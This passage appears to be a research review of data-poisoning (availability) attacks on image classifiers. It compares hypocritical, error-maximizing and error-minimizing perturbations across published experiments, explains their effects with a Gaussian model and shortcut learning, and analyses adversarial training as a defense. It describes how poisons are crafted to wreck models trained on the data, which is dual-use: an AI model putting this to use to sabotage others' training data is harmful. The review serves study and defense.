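Tao and colleagues measured the hypocritical poison in 2021 and again in 2022. Two other groups later reran it, both under the label HYPO. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) compared it with 11 other poisons, and *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that runs nine poisons under standardized training settings.

Every victim model in the table is a ResNet-18 trained normally on a fully poisoned CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last four columns give accuracy on clean test images, in percent. Random guessing would give 10%.

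| Experiment | Perturbations | Passes through the data | No poison | Hypocritical | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, 2021 | Per image | 150 | 94.62 | 61.35 | – | 15.70 |
| Tao and colleagues, 2021 | Class-wise | 150 | 94.62 | 13.58 | – | 9.40 |
| Fowl and colleagues, 2021 | Per image | 100 | 94.56 | – | 19.85 | 6.25 |
| Tao and colleagues, 2022 | Per image | 100 | 94.23 | 75.92 | 22.72 | 8.60 |
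| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Per image | 60 | 94.68 | 71.54 | 21.05 | 8.17 |
| Qin and colleagues, 2023 | Per image | 200 | – | 70.38 | 20.78 | 6.27 |

The order of the poisons is the same in every row. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, TensorClog was the only one of the 12 poisons weaker than the hypocritical one. This older method, designed to make the victim's gradients vanish, left clean accuracy at 88.70%. In the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, the hypocritical poison was the weakest of the nine, and the other eight left clean accuracy below 23%.

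A ResNet-18 trained on clean data misclassifies 5% to 6% of test images. Training on the per-image hypocritical poison raises that to between 24% and 39%, or four to seven times as many mistakes. Random noise of the same size does far less damage, leaving 90.52% accuracy according to Fowl and colleagues. But the poison is still weak protection for someone who wants to stop a company from learning from their photos, because the classifier remains right about seven times out of ten.

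### When a whole class shares a pattern

The class-wise version left a freshly trained model with 13.58% clean accuracy, slightly less than the 15.76% that Tao and colleagues measured for DeepConfuse, which took five days to generate its noise.

Random class-wise patterns lowered clean accuracy even further, to 10.12%, which supports the suspicion that repetition matters more than the pattern's content. Tao and colleagues remark that the victim model seemed to rely only on the random patterns, although the images still contained plenty of natural features.

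The class-wise figures have less support than the per-image ones. Tao and colleagues report a single training run for each poison, and Qin and colleagues benchmarked only per-image perturbations.

Even per-image hypocritical perturbations can be very damaging if only one class carries them. Liu and colleagues poisoned all the training images of automobiles and left the other nine classes clean. The victim then recognized only 4.00% of clean automobiles, compared with 0.10% under error-minimizing noise and none under error-maximizing perturbations. The victim probably learned to identify automobiles by the perturbation, which separated them from every other class in the training set but is absent from clean test images. When every class carries hypocritical perturbations, the victim loses much less accuracy.

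This matters for the protective use, where a person may control all the photos of their own face but nobody else's. A poison that looks weak when it covers a whole dataset could still protect that person. The automobile test is only suggestive, though, because face recognition involves thousands of people instead of ten classes.

### The strongest of the three

Fowl and colleagues made the most thorough study of error-maximizing perturbations as poisons. Their main crafting model was a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs on clean CIFAR-10. At each of the 250 PGD steps, they randomly augmented the image before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation would still work if a trainer augmented the images. In the targeted version, they perturbed each image toward the class three places further along the list, so cats moved toward frogs and frogs toward trucks.

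A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data got 6.25% of clean test images right with the untargeted version and 7.25% with the targeted one. Both are below chance, so the model must have learned something systematically wrong about the classes. It fit the poisoned training images, classifying 99.99% of them correctly, but got only 6.16% of their clean originals right.

The untargeted figure somewhat overstates the poison's typical strength. Fowl and colleagues say that this strength depends on the poison's random starting point, and that their tables show one of the better poisoned datasets. But the later reruns, which left clean accuracy between 6% and 9%, suggest that the large drop doesn't depend on a lucky start.

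The targeted version also holds up much better at smaller budgets and with more classes. Fowl and colleagues tested both on the full ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes:

| Victim's clean accuracy (%) | No poison | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.56 | 40.14 | 23.79 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
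| ImageNet | 66.56 | 45.07 | 3.57 | 36.63 | 1.45 |

On ImageNet, the targeted poison with half the perturbation budget reduced clean accuracy far more than the untargeted one with the full budget. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted perturbations are less predictive of the label when they concentrate in a few classes.

The targeted poison was also tested on a face recognition dataset, where only the photos of 50 people were perturbed and those of more than 10,000 others were left clean. Average accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%. Error-minimizing noise had reduced it to 16% in the same setting.

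Poisons made with more PGD steps leave the victim with lower clean accuracy. On a ResNet-18, 50 steps left 16.53%, 100 steps left 9.87% and 250 steps left 6.25%. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, left 76.35%, about as much as the hypocritical poison of 2022. Tao and colleagues' own error-maximizing poison left 15.70%, which may be higher than the other figures partly because they took only 100 steps.

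The best poison took Fowl and colleagues about six hours to craft in a typical CIFAR-10 run on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, including the time to train the crafting model. They say that using an existing model and a single restart, meaning one random starting point for the perturbations instead of several, would cut this time by a factor of roughly eight. The number of restarts may therefore explain some of the large differences in reported crafting times.

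The June 2021 version of the paper doesn't test a hypocritical poison made with the same crafting model, steps and augmentation, which would have required only changing the target back to the correct label. The only loss-minimizing poison in its comparison is error-minimizing noise. The cleanest comparison between the two directions is therefore still the one by Tao and colleagues, who changed only the target label and measured 61.35% against 15.70%.

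### Why the hypocritical figure runs from 61% to 76%

The lowest and highest figures for the per-image hypocritical poison both come from Tao and colleagues, one year apart. Much of the setup was the same: a ResNet-18 victim, 100 PGD steps, random crops and flips, and early stopping based on 1,000 held-out training images. There were three notable differences:

- The 2021 crafting model had only normal training. The 2022 one was the slightly robust model, whose brief adversarial training used a defense budget of 2/255.
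- The victims trained for 150 passes in 2021 and for 100 in 2022.
- Each PGD step was 1.6/255 long in 2021 and 0.8/255 in 2022.

Training length is an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues trained for 60 passes and Qin and colleagues for 200, yet their results differ by little more than one percentage point. Their learning rates also differed, which might have masked an effect, but there is no sign that longer training steadily lowers accuracy.

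The crafting model is a better candidate. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to craft their error-maximizing poison, the victim's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 81.79%. They attribute this to robust models relying on less brittle features, so that their perturbations contain less of what a normally trained victim learns. The crafting model used in 2022 was only slightly robust, so one would expect a smaller effect, though still in the right direction, and the same reasoning may not carry over fully to hypocritical perturbations.

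This can't fully explain the difference, though. Liu and colleagues list the hypocritical poison among those made with a fully trained model, and Qin and colleagues describe the model used to craft it only as pretrained. If both used normally trained models, as seems likely, their results should be close to the 2021 figure of 61%, but they are closer to the 2022 figure of 76%.

Differences of this size between research groups are common for such poisons. The neural tangent generalization attack, which uses a simplified mathematical model in place of the victim, is an extreme case. Models trained on its poisons had a clean accuracy of 11.15% in tests by Tao and colleagues, 22.76% in those by Qin and colleagues and 42.46% in those by Liu and colleagues. Results for error-minimizing noise varied by no more than three percentage points across the four experiments that included it.

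Chance in the victim's training probably explains only a little of the gap between the reported accuracies, since Liu and colleagues' two separate experiments with the hypocritical poison gave clean accuracies only 1.5 points apart, 71.54% and 73.06%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from how each group made its perturbations. When the crafting model is trained normally, about 70% is the best single estimate of the victim's clean accuracy, because two independent groups found it, while the 61% comes from one run.

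### Other budgets and other networks

Doubling the budget makes the hypocritical poison only moderately more damaging. Liu and colleagues measured 58.3% clean accuracy at 16/255, down from 71.54% at 8/255. Error-maximizing perturbations do more damage with a quarter of the larger budget. Fowl and colleagues measured 40.14% at 4/255 even for the untargeted version, so changing the target label reduces accuracy more than increasing the budget does.

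The ranking also holds under the ℓ2 norm. Tao and colleagues used a budget of 0.5 and a VGG-16 as both crafting model and victim, and all their poisons lowered accuracy sharply. The class-wise poisons, including the random patterns, lowered it the most. Among the per-image poisons, the error-maximizing one again lowered accuracy more than the hypocritical one.

Tao and colleagues also repeated two experiments from the DeepConfuse paper. One used CIFAR-10 with a VGG-11 victim. The other used only two ImageNet classes, bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and jellyfish, with a perturbation budget of a tenth of the full color range. Most of their poisons did about as much damage as DeepConfuse, but the two-class test set has only 100 images, too few to distinguish poisons of similar strength.

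To test transfer between networks, Liu and colleagues made their poisons with a ResNet-18 and then trained five other networks on them. One was a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and processes them with the kind of architecture used in language models. The table gives clean accuracy in percent:

| Victim | Hypocritical | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
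| ResNet-18 (same as crafting model) | 71.54 | 21.05 | 8.17 |
| ResNet-34 | 80.64 | 29.96 | 7.89 |
| VGG-19 | 81.59 | 34.70 | 8.59 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.48 | 30.61 | 8.64 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.27 | 30.10 | 10.02 |
| ViT | 67.49 | 18.84 | 41.32 |

The hypocritical poison did less damage to the four other convolutional networks than to ResNet-18, although Liu and colleagues conclude that all the poisons transfer well. Accuracy on those four was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. Going by Fowl and colleagues' figures, such networks reach roughly 92% to 95% on clean data, so the loss shrinks from about 23 points on ResNet-18 to between 10 and 15. Much of the damage disappeared even on ResNet-34, a deeper version of the same design. Error-minimizing noise also became weaker on these networks but was still very harmful, while error-maximizing perturbations kept almost all their strength.

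The transformer stayed below 70% accuracy on all 12 poisons, so its 67.49% may reflect a weaker classifier on such a small dataset rather than a larger loss than the other networks suffered. It is also the only network on which the error-maximizing poison clearly failed to transfer at full strength.

Fowl and colleagues also tested transfer by varying the crafting model. They made error-maximizing poisons with five networks and trained five kinds of victim on each poison. Clean accuracy ranged from about 6% to 24% across the 25 combinations. ResNet-18 produced the most damaging poison for every victim, and VGG-19's was generally among the least damaging. An error-maximizing poison thus greatly lowers the victim's clean accuracy even when the crafting model is poorly chosen, which is not true of the per-image hypocritical poison.

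### Training without human labels

All the experiments so far used human-labeled images. In self-supervised learning, a model instead trains on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. Tao and colleagues tested a version in which the model predicts whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task is meant to teach the model general features that a simple classifier can then use for another task.

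Poisoning is still possible without human labels, because hypocritical and error-maximizing perturbations only need a correct answer for each image, and here the angle can replace the class label. A hypocritical perturbation would then make the crafting model more confident in the correct angle.

Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict image rotations on data poisoned with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They then froze its features and fitted a logistic regression on them to predict CIFAR-10 labels. The network had relied largely on the poisons to predict rotation, so its features were poor for classifying the images, even though the logistic regression was trained on clean labeled data.

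In the experiment, the poisons harmed a model that never saw a class label during its main training, but the poisoner knew which task the trainer would use. Someone who releases photos for general viewing would have to guess whether a scraper will train on rotations, human labels or something else.

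## Why strengthening correct features does less damage than planting wrong ones

The error-maximizing poison does far more damage than the per-image hypocritical one, although the two differ only in their target label. Tao and colleagues explain the difference with a small mathematical model in which they can calculate a victim's accuracy exactly. The model correctly predicts which poison is more harmful, but it greatly underestimates the harm that the hypocritical one does.

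### One strong feature and many weak ones

The model is a general version of the toy example with one strong measurement and 40,000 faint ones. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

strong feature = y + noise

each of the d weak features = yη + noise

Each feature has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, so each class is a Gaussian cloud centered at μ = (1, η, …, η) for y = +1 and at −μ for y = −1. The mean η is small and d is large.

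The poisoner has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η and changes only the weak features. As in the toy example, the error-maximizing poison shifts their mean from η to −η, and the hypocritical poison shifts it to 3η. The strong feature keeps its mean of 1 under both poisons. A real poison would move that mean by 2η as well, but this hardly matters when η is small.

The victim is the best possible classifier for the poisoned data, as if it had unlimited training examples. For two such clouds with centers m and −m, the log-odds of +1 are 2(m · x)/σ². The best classifier therefore predicts the sign of m · x, weighting each feature by its mean. The strong feature always gets a weight of 1. The weak features each get a weight of η after training on clean data, 3η on the hypocritical poison and −η on the error-maximizing one.

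### Accuracy on clean data

If the victim gives every weak feature the weight a, its score for a clean input of class +1 follows a normal distribution with mean 1 + daη and standard deviation σ√(1 + da²). The victim classifies the input correctly when the score is positive, which happens with probability Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, the probability of a correct classification is the same for class −1.

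Writing t for dη² and putting in the three values of a gives the clean accuracy after each kind of training:

- No poison: Φ( √(1 + t) / σ )
- Hypocritical: Φ( (1 + 3t) / (σ√(1 + 9t)) )
- Error-maximizing: Φ( (1 − t) / (σ√(1 + t)) )

The quantity t measures how informative the weak features are as a group. At t = 1, together they are exactly as informative as the strong feature.

Tao and colleagues prove that these accuracies always come in the order listed, with the error-maximizing poison the most harmful. The first accuracy must be the highest because no classifier can beat the best one for clean data. When t is 1 or more, the hypocritical accuracy is higher than the error-maximizing accuracy because it is above 50%, while the other is at most 50%. When t is below 1, squaring both fractions and multiplying out the denominators shows that the hypocritical side is larger by 32t².

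With σ = 1, the formulas give these accuracies in percent:

| t | Weak features needed if η = 0.01 | No poison | Hypocritical | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3,333 | 87.6 | 84.1 | 71.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 15.9 |

In the middle row, for example, the hypocritical value is Φ(4/√10) = Φ(1.265), and the error-maximizing value is Φ(0), a coin flip.

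After error-maximizing training, the victim counts each weak feature as evidence for the wrong class. This false evidence exactly cancels the strong feature at t = 1 and outweighs it at t = 3. More weak features make the result worse.

After hypocritical training, the victim still counts every feature as evidence for the correct class, but it gives the weak ones three times the weight it should. Weak features are noisy, and tripling their weights triples their contribution to the average score but multiplies the variance they add by nine. As the number of weak features grows, their noise averages out and the excess weight matters less. The hypocritical accuracy therefore falls at first and then recovers. At σ = 1, its lowest point is 82.7%, when t = 1/9, which is slightly below the 84.1% that the strong feature gives alone.

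The weights of a linear classifier define a direction, and in this model the classifier's clean accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the best one. In the three rows of the table, the error-maximizing poison turns the victim 60, 90 and 120 degrees away from the best direction, while the hypocritical poison turns it 30, 27 and 19 degrees away.

### The predicted loss is too small

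When ε = 2η, the hypocritical poison can turn the victim by at most 30 degrees, so clean accuracy falls by no more than about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the noise level and the number of weak features. The measured loss on CIFAR-10 is 18 to 33 points, five to nine times that limit.

A larger budget relative to the weak features reduces the mismatch. If ε = 8η, the hypocritical poison raises their mean to 9η. At t = 1/9 and σ = 1, the victim's accuracy is 73.6%, compared with 85.4% without poison, a loss of nearly 12 points. With the same budget, the error-maximizing poison shifts the mean to −7η and lowers accuracy to 53.5%, so it still does more damage.

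In general, if the hypocritical poison raises the mean to kη, the clean accuracy is

Φ( (1 + kt) / (σ√(1 + k²t)) )

As k grows, the strong feature influences the decision less, and the accuracy falls toward Φ(√t / σ), the accuracy of the weak features alone. The accuracy cannot fall below 50%, because the weak features still point to the correct class.

One can reproduce a drop from 94% to 70%, which is typical of the experiments, only if the weak features are poor evidence even as a group, with t below about 0.13. At t = 0.05, the budget has to be about 35 times η. These choices also limit the error-maximizing poison, which can lower accuracy only to 1 − Φ(√t / σ), in this case above 30%. Informative weak features make the error-maximizing poison very damaging but the hypocritical one mild, so it is hard to get severe damage from both.

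The 30% is not directly comparable with the measured 6% to 16%, because the model has two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. The larger problem is that nobody knows η for real images, or whether one number could describe all their non-robust features. Varying ε/η lets the model fit a wide range of losses, so a good fit would be little evidence for it. Its explanation of the order of the losses is more convincing, because the order does not depend on these choices.

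### Evidence that victims learn the wrong features

Under the model, networks trained on the error-maximizing poison learn real features but associate them with the wrong class. Fowl and colleagues tested this in several ways.

When the poisoner had pushed the training images of dogs toward "cat", the victim model tended to classify clean images of cats as dogs. It had evidently learned the cat features in the perturbations and linked them to the label "dog". The victim's mistakes thus followed the poisoner's choice of target classes, even though the perturbations were crafted on a separate network. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the poison merely stopped the victim from learning.

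Next, Fowl and colleagues kept the poisoned images but changed each label to the class that the crafting model predicted. A ResNet-18 trained on the relabeled data reached 78.98% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 6.25% with the original labels. To check whether the new labels could help simply by revealing how the crafting model divides up images, they had it label photographs of house numbers, which contain no CIFAR-10 objects, and trained on those. The accuracy was only 30.19%, so most of the information must have been in the perturbed images.

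They also removed every picture of a cat from the relabeled training set. The new classifier could still recognize clean cats, even though the only training images labeled "cat" were pictures of airplanes that the poisoner had perturbed toward that class.

A victim can therefore have learned a lot even when its accuracy is below chance. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on various poisons, froze every layer but the last, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. Error-maximizing perturbations and per-image error-minimizing noise both make networks fail on clean images. With the new last layer, the network trained on error-maximizing perturbations reached 69.99% accuracy. The one trained on error-minimizing noise reached only 39.56%, barely more than the 35.97% of a network with random weights.

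Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, measured how much the training loss can change when the weights of a single layer shift slightly. The loss hardly changed for networks trained on most poisons, which they take as a sign that the weights had stopped learning, but the error-maximizing poison was the exception. They suggest that it works as conventional poisoning and does not make the data unlearnable.

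However, misleading the crafting model is not enough to plant wrong features. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues made one poison by shifting the colors of each image until a classifier mislabeled it. A ResNet-18 not used to craft the poison mislabeled 94.95% of the altered images, but a victim trained on them still reached 86.93% clean accuracy. The planted feature must also help the victim predict the labels, which depends on how consistently the feature occurs in each class.

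### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

The victim in the Gaussian model uses every feature and weights each according to its mean. Real networks learn step by step and may never use some features in their training data. Tao and colleagues point to two related findings that could explain why their victims relied so heavily on faint patterns. The first, simplicity bias, is a network's tendency to rely on the simplest features that predict the label. The second, gradient starvation, occurs when one feature has already made the loss so small that little gradient remains for learning the others.

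An artificial dataset called MNIST-CIFAR shows how extreme the bias can be. Each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck, so either half reveals the class. After normal training, a VGG-16 classified 99.9% of such test images correctly. When the test images' digits were randomized, its accuracy fell to 49.1%, no better than guessing, so it had learned nothing usable from the photographs. Tao and colleagues got nearly the same result with a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121.

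Hypocritical perturbations could have a similar effect because they make the training data easier. In the Gaussian model with t = 1 and σ = 1, the strengthened weak features alone classify 99.9% of the poisoned training inputs correctly. A network that learned these features first would have little gradient left for the strong one. If it never learned the strong feature, its clean accuracy would be 84.1%, a loss of 8 points instead of 2.4. At t = 1/3, the loss would be almost 16 points, close to the smallest loss measured on CIFAR-10. A victim with this bias could lose a lot of accuracy even if ε were not enormously larger than η.

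This calculation shows only that the explanation could work. It assumes that a network learns the weak features first. No one has published measurements of which features a network trained on hypocritically perturbed data learns, or in what order.

### Perturbations as shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that availability attacks work by adding shortcuts to the training data. They trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone to predict the label of each perturbation's original image. It fitted 100% of the perturbations from DeepConfuse, the neural tangent attack, error-minimizing noise and targeted error-maximizing attacks, and 91.5% of those from untargeted error-maximizing attacks. The same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% of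 the clean CIFAR-10 images.

Yu and colleagues then created separable noise without using any images or a crafting model. They assigned each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around that corner, and enlarged each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise had 13.54% accuracy on clean images. When Liu and colleagues moved such noise at random from one training image to another, their victim model predicted the noise's label 94.10% of the time, which shows that its predictions depended on the noise rather than the picture.

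Class-wise perturbations offer an especially easy shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a linear classifier can always separate them if no two classes share a pattern. This may explain why the class-wise hypocritical poison is much stronger than the per-image one and only about as strong as random class-wise patterns.

The hypocritical poison in the Gaussian model adds the same shift to every input of a class, which makes it a class-wise poison, and the model predicts that it will do only mild damage. On CIFAR-10, however, the class-wise hypocritical poison did nearly as much damage as the error-maximizing poison. The prediction fits the per-image poison better, even though the poison in the model is class-wise.

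### Limits of the shortcut explanation

Experiments by Yu and colleagues show that linear separability alone is not enough for an attack to succeed, although they call it a sufficient condition. When they left out the step that enlarges each number into a patch, victim models trained with ordinary crops and flips kept a high clean accuracy.

Random class-wise patterns are just as separable, but their effect is erratic. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues found that such patterns left a ResNet-18 with 18.45% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 but did no damage at 0.5, where the network reached 93.76%. At the larger budget, a DenseNet fell to 9.96% while a VGG-19 stayed at 81.98%. Tao and colleagues had seen the opposite at a budget of 0.5, where DenseNet-121 was the network that resisted. Evidently, not every deep network will learn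 a pattern that a linear classifier can separate.

A poison doesn't have to be linearly separable to work, either. In an autoregressive perturbation, each value is a weighted sum of the values next to it, and the weights depend on the class. In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of these perturbations, fewer than it could of clean images, yet the poison left a ResNet-18 with 11.75% clean accuracy. A convolutional network with only three layers can classify the perturbations perfectly, because its filters compare neighboring pixels. The damage therefore probably depends on how easily the victim's own architecture can detect the pattern.

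Learning speed gives some support to this broader view. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 poisons and recorded how soon the training loss fell below 0.5. Poisons for which this happened sooner tended to have a lower peak accuracy, the highest clean accuracy at any time during training. The network trained on an error-maximizing poison peaked at 57.30% and ended at 8.15%. It seems to have learned useful features from the pictures at first and relied on the planted ones later. The Gaussian model describes only the finished classifier, so it cannot represent this change.

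None of these separability tests included hypocritical perturbations. The per-image ones are probably separable too, since error-maximizing perturbations are and the calculation differs only in its target. If so, separability cannot explain why the per-image hypocritical poison is weak, and the content of the perturbation must also matter. Clean images contain weaker versions of the strengthened features of the correct class, so a victim model that relies on those features still classifies many clean images correctly. If the victim has instead learned to recognize one exact pattern per class, clean images contain nothing like that pattern, even if it began as a helpful one.

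Refitting the last layer would test this idea directly. A network trained on the per-image hypocritical poison should recover most of its accuracy, because it has the right features but the wrong weights. A network trained on the class-wise version should recover much less.

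## Adversarial training restores clean accuracy

A trainer can undo most of the damage from these poisons without knowing how the poisoner made them. In 2021 Tao and colleagues trained networks adversarially on six poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, which restored clean accuracy to between 82% and 87%, about what adversarial training achieves on clean data. They also proved a guarantee for every poison within a given perturbation budget.

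### The proof

Suppose the poisoner turns an image x into x′ = x + p, with ‖p‖ ≤ ε, and keeps the correct label y.

1. The original image is x = x′ − p. Since −p is exactly as large as p, the original lies within ε of the poisoned image.
2. Adversarial training with a defense budget of ε searches for the change δ that makes the loss on x′ + δ as high as possible. One of the permitted changes is δ = −p, which restores the original.
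3. A maximum is at least as large as any value it ranges over, so

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′ + δ, y) ≥ L(θ, x, y)

4. Averaging over all images, the worst-case loss around the poisoned data is at least as high as the ordinary loss on the clean originals.

This holds for any weights θ. If adversarial training brings the average worst-case loss down to 0.5, the average loss on the original images is at most 0.5, although the trainer has never seen them. By the same argument, a model that classifies 70% of the poisoned images correctly under every permitted change must classify at least 70% of the originals correctly.

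Tao and colleagues state the theorem for whole data distributions instead of individual images. They compare the clean and poisoned distributions using the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the farthest any input has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is also symmetric, so the same reasoning applies.

### Limits of the guarantee

The bound can be very loose. In 2022, Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. The model classified about half of the test images correctly under attack, so the bound guaranteed only about 50% accuracy without an attack, but the actual figure was 82%.

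The defense budget must also be at least as large as the attack budget, or δ = −p may not be among the permitted changes. The one-pixel shortcut, a poison that can change a single pixel by any amount, lies outside the region that the defense searches. In the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, victim models trained on it had 14.69% clean accuracy after normal training and 14.95% after adversarial training.

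The shape of that region matters as well as its size. On the MNIST-CIFAR images, normally trained networks learn only the digits and ignore the photographs. In earlier work, a VGG-16 adversarially trained with changes of up to 0.3 to every value in the image still scored only 51.6% when the test digits were random. Tao and colleagues instead let the inner search change the digit completely but not the photograph, and accuracy rose to 91.2%. However, they knew where the shortcut was, and someone training on scraped data usually wouldn't.

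Finally, the theorem is about the expected loss over a distribution, but a trainer has only a finite sample. A low worst-case loss on 50,000 training images does not ensure a low loss on new ones, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the defense depends on this generalization. PGD may also miss the worst permitted change, and the trainer then measures a lower loss than the one in the theorem. Tao and colleagues suggest certified training, which computes provable limits on the worst-case loss, as a possible replacement.

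### Two routes to recovery

The Gaussian model, with its one strong feature and many weak ones, shows how the recovery can happen. The attack budget and the trainer's defense budget are both 2η. Against a linear classifier, the worst permitted change moves every feature by 2η in the direction that hurts the classifier most. A feature that averages 3η in favor of the correct class therefore counts for only η. If a feature's average is smaller than 2η in size, this change can make it count against any classifier that uses it, so the best weight for it is zero.

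Applying this rule to each kind of training data gives the following weights, up to a common scale:

| Training data | Mean of the strong feature | Mean of each weak feature | Weights after normal training | Weights after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | η | 1 and η | 1 and 0 |
| Error-maximizing | 1 | −η | 1 and −η | 1 and 0 |
| Hypocritical | 1 | 3η | 1 and 3η | 1 − 2η and η |

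On error-maximizing data, the robust classifier does not use the weak features. They no longer push its predictions toward the wrong class, but it also loses the correct information they carry in clean data. Its clean accuracy is Φ(1/σ), or 84.1% when σ = 1, however many weak features there are.

On hypocritical data, the inner search subtracts the same 2η that the poisoner added. The robust classifier keeps the weak features, but at a third of the weight they had after normal training, which is almost exactly the weight they deserve. Its clean accuracy is

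Φ( (1 − 2η + t) / (σ√((1 − 2η)² + t)) )

where t = dη², as before. With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, this gives 87.6%, 92.1% and 97.7% for t = 1/3, 1 and 3. To one decimal place, these are the accuracies of the best classifier for clean data.

In the model, adversarial training on clean data discards the weak features because their mean, η, is smaller than the defense budget, so it reaches only 84.1% clean accuracy. The model predicts that adversarial training on hypocritical data will give higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, because the classifier again relies on features that small changes can reverse.

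### Measured recovery on CIFAR-10

In the main test by Tao and colleagues, the attack and defense budgets were both 8/255 and the victim was a ResNet-18. The inner search took seven PGD steps from a random starting point. They also tried two variants of adversarial training. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that an attacker can easily push into another class, and FAT stops the inner search soon after the model misclassifies the image. As a control, they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives clean accuracy in percent:

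| Training data | Normal training | Random noise | Adversarial training | GAIRAT | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 81.90 | 87.43 |
| Hypocritical, per image | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 82.68 | 88.98 |
| Error-maximizing, per image | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 79.61 | 86.05 |
| Hypocritical, class-wise | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 82.81 | 84.22 |
| Error-maximizing, class-wise | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 82.05 | 84.39 |
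| Random class-wise patterns | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 82.28 | 87.78 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 79.96 | 85.51 |

Adversarial training removes nearly all the differences between the poisons. The per-image error-maximizing poison lowers clean accuracy by 79 points in a normally trained network, but by only one point in an adversarially trained one.

Random noise barely helps, except against the random patterns. It moves each color value up or down regardless of what the model relies on, so its effects on the model's output largely cancel out. Adversarial training's inner search instead moves thousands of values in a coordinated direction.

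Tao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two between poisons may be chance. Still, per-image hypocritical data beat clean data under all three kinds of adversarial training, as the Gaussian model predicts, and their 2022 experiments found a much clearer gap. The table gives the clean accuracies that Tao and colleagues measured after adversarial training at 8/255. Their slightly robust crafting model produced all the poisons except the error-maximizing one on CIFAR-10, which came from a normally trained crafting model:

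| Dataset | Clean data | Hypocritical | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 88.07 | 77.35 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.95 | 96.06 | 87.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 52.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 49.52 |

Five other networks also reached clean accuracy 3 to 10 points higher when trained on hypocritical data than on clean data. Someone who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that the poison had improved the training set.

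Adversarial training also restored accuracy in the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, but the results were less favorable. Accuracy reached 81.49% on hypocritical data, 79.92% on error-maximizing data and 82.51% on data with error-minimizing noise. The comparison does not include adversarial training on clean data, so it cannot show whether the hypocritical poison helped or hurt. The gain over normal training was only 11 points for the hypocritical poison, compared with 74 for the error-maximizing one.

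The defense also worked without human labels. Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a network to predict how poisoned images had been rotated. Its features were slightly better for classifying CIFAR-10 than those a normally trained network learned from clean images.

### The price of the defense

Adversarial training lowers accuracy from 94.62% to 85.18% even when the training data is clean. FAT reduces the drop from more than nine points to about seven. Adversarial training is also slow, because with seven PGD steps every weight update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Tao and colleagues add that it may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

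Whether adversarial training is worth its drawbacks depends on the poison. Against error-maximizing perturbations, it reaches about 84% clean accuracy, compared with 16% or less for normal training. Against per-image hypocritical perturbations, normal training already reaches about 70% in most experiments, and adversarial training adds perhaps 10 to 25 points.

### Choosing the defense budget

A smaller defense budget lowers clean accuracy less and is often sufficient. Tao and colleagues tested a range of ℓ2 defense budgets on a ResNet-18 against poisons with an attack budget of 0.5. For both per-image poisons, clean accuracy was highest at a defense budget of about 0.25, half the attack budget. The class-wise versions needed about 0.4, while 0.1 was enough to remove much of the damage from random class-wise patterns. Budgets above the best value lowered accuracy only slightly, but budgets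 that were too small failed to stop the poison.

The theorem gives no guarantee at half the attack budget, but the Gaussian model partly explains this result. The error-maximizing poison leaves each weak feature with a mean of −η. A defense budget of η, half the poisoner's 2η, is enough to make the classifier drop these features. For the hypocritical poison, half the budget removes only half the added strength, so the best defense budget in this model is close to the full 2η. The measured optimum was lower, probably because adversarial training on real images reduces accuracy more as its budget grows.

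A 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues separates the two effects. They trained networks adversarially on clean images and on images carrying their PIL poison, which has an attack budget of 8/255 and leaves a normally trained network with about 13% accuracy:

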